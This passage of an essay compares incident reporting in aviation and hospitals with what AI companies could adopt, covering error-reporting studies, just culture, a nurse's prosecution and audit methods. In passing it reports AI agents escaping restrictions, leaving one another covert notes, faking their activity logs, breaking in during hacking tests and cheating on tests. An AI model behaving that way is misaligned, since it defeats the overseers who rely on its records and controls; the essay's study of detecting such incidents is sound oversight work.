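AI companies resemble airlines in some of the ways that make shared reporting useful. In both industries, near misses are far more common than disasters, front-line staff often see them first, and companies share some equipment and suppliers. The configuration mistake at the testing company Irregular affected several developers, much as one confusing landing approach misled pilots at two airlines. An early report from any one developer could have warned the others.

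The AI industry has no equivalent of NASA, which takes confidential safety reports from pilots. California's attorney general can receive reports from some employees but can also sue their employer, and evaluators such as METR depend on the companies for access. Pilots can write to NASA without their airline's permission, but AI engineers would need a law or a standing promise from their employer to have the same freedom. The closest match to NASA would be a government institute that studies AI but cannot punish anyone, provided it could keep commercial secrets.

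The FAA can also give pilots a strong incentive to report, because it controls the licences they need to work. AI engineers need no such licence and are more likely to fear dismissal or the loss of their shares, which a regulator's immunity would not prevent. Only their employer, or a strong law against retaliation, can offer them comparable protection. A regulator could still bargain with the companies, for example by reducing penalties for a developer that promptly reports its own accidental breach.

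Aviation also has clearer definitions. The FAA counts a near midair collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, or when a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. ASRS accepts reports of anything unsafe, but shared definitions let analysts group similar events and compare airports. AI developers have no agreed measure of when a model has escaped its restrictions. A company with a worse record than OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control could report a lower number by defining the term more narrowly. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that staff must escalate would be more useful to outsiders if other developers adopted the same one.

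Removing names would also protect AI staff less well than aviation staff. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft in the United States, and a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any crew. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and perhaps four people would know about a particular test. A neutral body could hold back a report until it had several similar ones, or publish the hazard without describing the incident, but the warning would then be later or vaguer. If the danger were urgent, the body might have to ask the engineer who reported it whether she would risk being recognised by her employer.

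## Medicine: how much staff report, and whether just culture changes it

NASA can't count the mistakes that pilots don't report to it. Unreported harm is easier to estimate in hospitals because nurses and doctors write down most of what happens to a patient. Reviewers can read the notes later, look for harm and check whether anyone reported it.

### Better-led units recorded more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) tested whether well-led hospital units make fewer medication errors, and found that they recorded more. Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts and visiting each unit every day, and by collecting confidential reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Unit rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7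 errors per 1,000 patient-days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a questionnaire about their unit and its nurse manager.

Units whose staff rated their manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Differences in how ill patients were did not explain this.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

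The way errors came to light also supports this conclusion. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. If good managers had caused more errors, the charts should have shown the increase too. With only eight units, however, chance could explain the gap. Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report also had a weaker link with error rates, which was not statistically significant. She acknowledges that her data cannot separate errors made from errors detected.

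Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* found fewer reported medication errors in nursing units that combined careful safety habits with a trusted manager. The two studies are compatible, because a good manager can both prevent errors and lead staff to report more of those that occur. The number of reported errors may rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

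Suppose one ward makes 40 errors a month and its staff report a tenth of them, while another makes 20 and its staff report half. An executive who sees four reports from the first ward and ten from the second will worry more about the second, although the first makes twice as many errors. If a new manager then cuts the first ward's errors to 30 and persuades staff to report 40 percent of them, the number of reports triples to 12, even though patients are safer. The executive needs a separate estimate of the errors to interpret either ward's count.

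### How much harm hospitals miss

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) made such an estimate for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Its reviewers randomly sampled 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses read the records for signs of possible harm, such as a dose of a drug that reverses an overdose. The reviewers also flagged patients who had developed a new condition in hospital or returned within 30 days. Doctors then examined the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

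The inspector general sent each hospital a description of its events and asked whether its incident reporting systems had captured them. Of the 293 events hospitals answered for, the systems had captured 40, or about 14 percent, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true capture rate may be slightly higher, because the hospitals were searching records from two years earlier.

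The reviewers found far more events than the reporting systems did because their count did not depend on a busy nurse deciding that something was worth reporting. Hospital administrators thought that staff had probably not considered 62 percent of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error, or because the harm was a known side effect or a common problem. Staff reported every patient fall but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Another 25 percent of events were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report.

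These explanations may also fit the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026. The administrators did not mention fear, perhaps because it mattered little or because they were among the people staff feared.

The inspector general repeated the study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals missed 49 percent of harm events, an apparent improvement from 86 percent in the earlier study.

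| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Events hospitals gave answers about | 293 | 266 |
| Events captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Events missed | 86% | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in any reporting or surveillance system |
| Captured events investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
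| Captured events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of the same 48 |

The two reports measured somewhat different things, because the second also counted harm that hospitals had detected by other means. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that a review of medical records flagged 54 percent of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40 percent. Hospitals seem to have improved at least partly by looking for harm themselves. Staff still often applied a narrow definition of harm, and did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm.

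Hospitals were also slow to pass on some of what they recorded. In the 2012 report, staff entered 11 of the 40 events in a department's own log, such as one for wounds or infections. The people responsible for safety across the hospital usually saw only a periodic summary. In one case, they learned of a pressure sore only at the end of the month.

Hospitals did worse at disclosing harm events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and that they reported five of those 15. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths. The sample is small, and confusion about the rules probably explains some of the failures, but the hospitals already had all of these events on file.

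### Hospitals that say they have a just culture

Many hospitals have tried to encourage reporting by adopting just culture. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) compared hospitals' answers to a survey about just culture with their published quality ratings and with a national survey of hospital staff. Of the 270 hospitals that responded, 211 said they had adopted just culture, but their quality ratings were no better than those of the other hospitals.

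Staff also seemed nearly as afraid as before. Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that just over half of staff in the national survey felt that their mistakes were held against them, about the same as a decade earlier. Managers rated these questions about 20 percent higher than other staff did. A director who asks managers whether people feel safe reporting mistakes will therefore probably get an overly positive answer.

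The study is evidence against announcing a just culture, but weaker evidence against practicing one, because a hospital could say it had adopted a just culture after a training day and a new policy document while its managers went on treating nurses as before. The national survey also included hospitals that had never adopted one. Still, if adoption by most hospitals had greatly reduced the fear of punishment, the national figures should have changed more than they did.

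More recent research has mostly measured outcomes other than reporting. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of health workers involved in incidents. Staff in just and supportive workplaces generally suffered less distress and recovered better. But none of the studies followed staff over time to see whether such a workplace made them more likely to report incidents or speak up. Most were one-time surveys, so staff who were coping well may simply have described their employer more favorably.

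Tasker, Jones and Brake interviewed 20 doctors, medical students and managers at one British hospital trust for *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* (2023) and found that a perception of blame persisted. Mersey Care, a trust in north-west England, has had more encouraging results with *restorative* just culture, which addresses who was hurt and what they need before who was at fault. *The last resort*, a paper on staff discipline in the health service, notes that suspensions and dismissals fell there while reports of adverse events rose. Mersey Care may have had better results because it changed how it treated people as well as its written policy. But results from one trust without a comparison group can't show that the new approach caused the rise in reports.

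### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get a sedative called Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. She could not find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, so she used an override, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Murphey died the next day. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it, and Vanderbilt fired her within weeks.

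Vanderbilt was much less open with outsiders. The nurse had reported the error to superiors immediately, but the hospital did not report it to regulators. It settled with the family, and the original death certificate recorded a natural death. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous tip about ten months later.

Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019. They argued that she had missed repeated warnings, because vecuronium is a powder and Versed is a liquid, and the vial's cap warned of a paralysing agent. Vaught said that nurses at Vanderbilt routinely used the override at the time because of problems with the cabinets. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

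The mixed verdict shows that just culture and criminal law differ on when to punish. In Tennessee, people are reckless if they know of a grave risk and disregard it, and criminally negligent if they fail to notice one that they should have noticed. David Marx's model reserves punishment for people who consciously disregard a risk. On the jury's view of the facts, he would presumably have recommended coaching for Vaught and a safer cabinet, but the law allowed a conviction. Even a hospital that followed just culture could not have promised her that a prosecutor would do the same.

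The American Nurses Association warned that the case would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. There is little evidence that reporting fell, and people are poor at predicting whether they will stay silent. Prosecutions for medical errors are also very rare, so most nurses have more to fear from their employer or licensing board. But nurses across the country had seen prosecutors use a colleague's frank account of her mistake against her. Kentucky responded in 2024 with a law that shields health workers from criminal liability for errors, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate harm.

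### What hospital boards hear

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of more than 700 nonprofit hospital boards in the United States for a study published in 2010. Finances were on the agenda of every meeting at 93 percent of the hospitals, and quality of care at 63 percent. At hospitals with poor quality scores, no chair thought their hospital was worse than a typical one, and 58 percent thought it was better. Evidently, directors could discuss quality regularly and still not know how their hospital was doing.

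Attentive boards may well improve care, but this is hard to prove. In a 2015 study of hospitals in the United States and England, Thomas Tsai, Jha and colleagues found that managers monitored clinical quality better where boards paid more attention to it, and that better-managed hospitals provided better care. The study could not rule out the possibility that good hospitals also attract attentive directors.

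At Stafford Hospital in England, where many patients suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009, the board had access to both statistics and staff reports. The nurse Helene Donnelly filed about 100 incident reports, many of them about the emergency department, and got little response. When national figures showed an unusually high death rate, the hospital trust's leaders blamed how it had recorded its data. Robert Francis's public inquiry concluded in 2013 that the board had not listened enough to patients and staff. Even a few of Donnelly's reports would have given directors reason to doubt that the data was the only problem.

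Sending leaders to listen may not help on its own. In an experiment published in 2015, Anita Tucker and Sara Singer randomly chose hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers visited wards, asked staff about problems and worked with them on solutions. On average, the programme lowered nurses' ratings of performance. Wards did better when managers began with easy problems, and when a senior manager was responsible for getting problems solved. Tucker and Singer thought that starting with easy problems helped because it led to more action. Leaders who ask for bad news and then do little about it may leave staff more discouraged than before.

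### What AI companies could copy

An AI company could adapt the inspector general's method fairly directly. Software would screen transcripts and network logs for signs of trouble, such as a new administrator account or a password the model had no permission to use. Specialists would read what it flagged. For each serious event, an auditor would ask who had known about it, when, and whom they had told. Anthropic took the first two steps when it searched its past hacking tests in July 2026, but it missed one break-in because the search skipped some transcripts. An auditor should therefore check that the records are complete before relying on them.

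Comparing the auditors' list with the staff's reports also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose staff report 30 incidents in one quarter, and auditors, working separately, find 40, including 12 that staff also reported. Staff reported 30 percent of the incidents the auditors found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. The real total is probably higher, because incidents that are hard for staff to notice tend to be hard for auditors to notice too.

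A company should also tell people what happened to their reports. In US hospital surveys, staff who say they get feedback about errors also tend to say that people report errors often. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) attributes the 2025 results more to futility than to fear. That explanation goes a little beyond the evidence, since the most common reason for missing an event was that staff did not think it was harm. But hospitals made changes after only 11 of the 48 captured events that the inspector general could trace, so a nurse who saw little point in reporting would have had some reason to. California's SB 53 already requires monthly updates for some employees at AI companies who file reports, and companies could send these updates to everyone who files one.

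Protecting people who report is harder, because a company can promise only what it controls. It can commit not to dismiss an engineer who reports her own honest mistake, and let someone other than her manager decide whether it was honest. It can't stop a prosecutor from using her report, but it could warn her beforehand and pay for an independent lawyer. Staff will judge the promise by what happens to colleagues such as Jasmine Wang, who says she reported her own mistake to OpenAI before it dismissed her.

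### Rare and unfamiliar dangers

Hospital harm is common enough to measure with a modest sample. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of Medicare patients suffered harm during their stay, and reviewers identified 299 events among 770 patients. Anthropic's first search found one break-in for roughly every 47,000 test runs. A random sample of 770 runs would have had less than a 2 percent chance of including one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, reviewers would have needed to read about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic had.

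Software can read every transcript, whereas few hospitals could afford to have nurses reread every chart. But someone has to tell the software what to look for. In medicine that is mostly known, because doctors have been describing infections and pressure sores for centuries, but OpenAI had no established category for agents leaving one another notes. AI companies' records may also be less trustworthy in one respect, because a model can tamper with its own records and a patient can't. OpenAI's agents, for example, faked parts of their activity logs.

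Companies could still learn from the minor misbehaviour they often see, such as cheating on tests. In both of the inspector general's studies, hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. If AI companies are similar, the share of minor incidents that staff report is a reasonable first guess at the share of serious ones they would report. That guess is least reliable for a danger nobody has seen before, since staff may not recognise it.

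A drill could test that case more directly. The board's safety committee could ask an auditor to plant a realistic but harmless record of a model doing something new and alarming, then time how long the news takes to reach the directors. If it never reaches them, the auditor can find the last person who saw it and ask why it went no further. The committee should hold such drills only occasionally, because responders who expect them may mistake a real alarm for a test.
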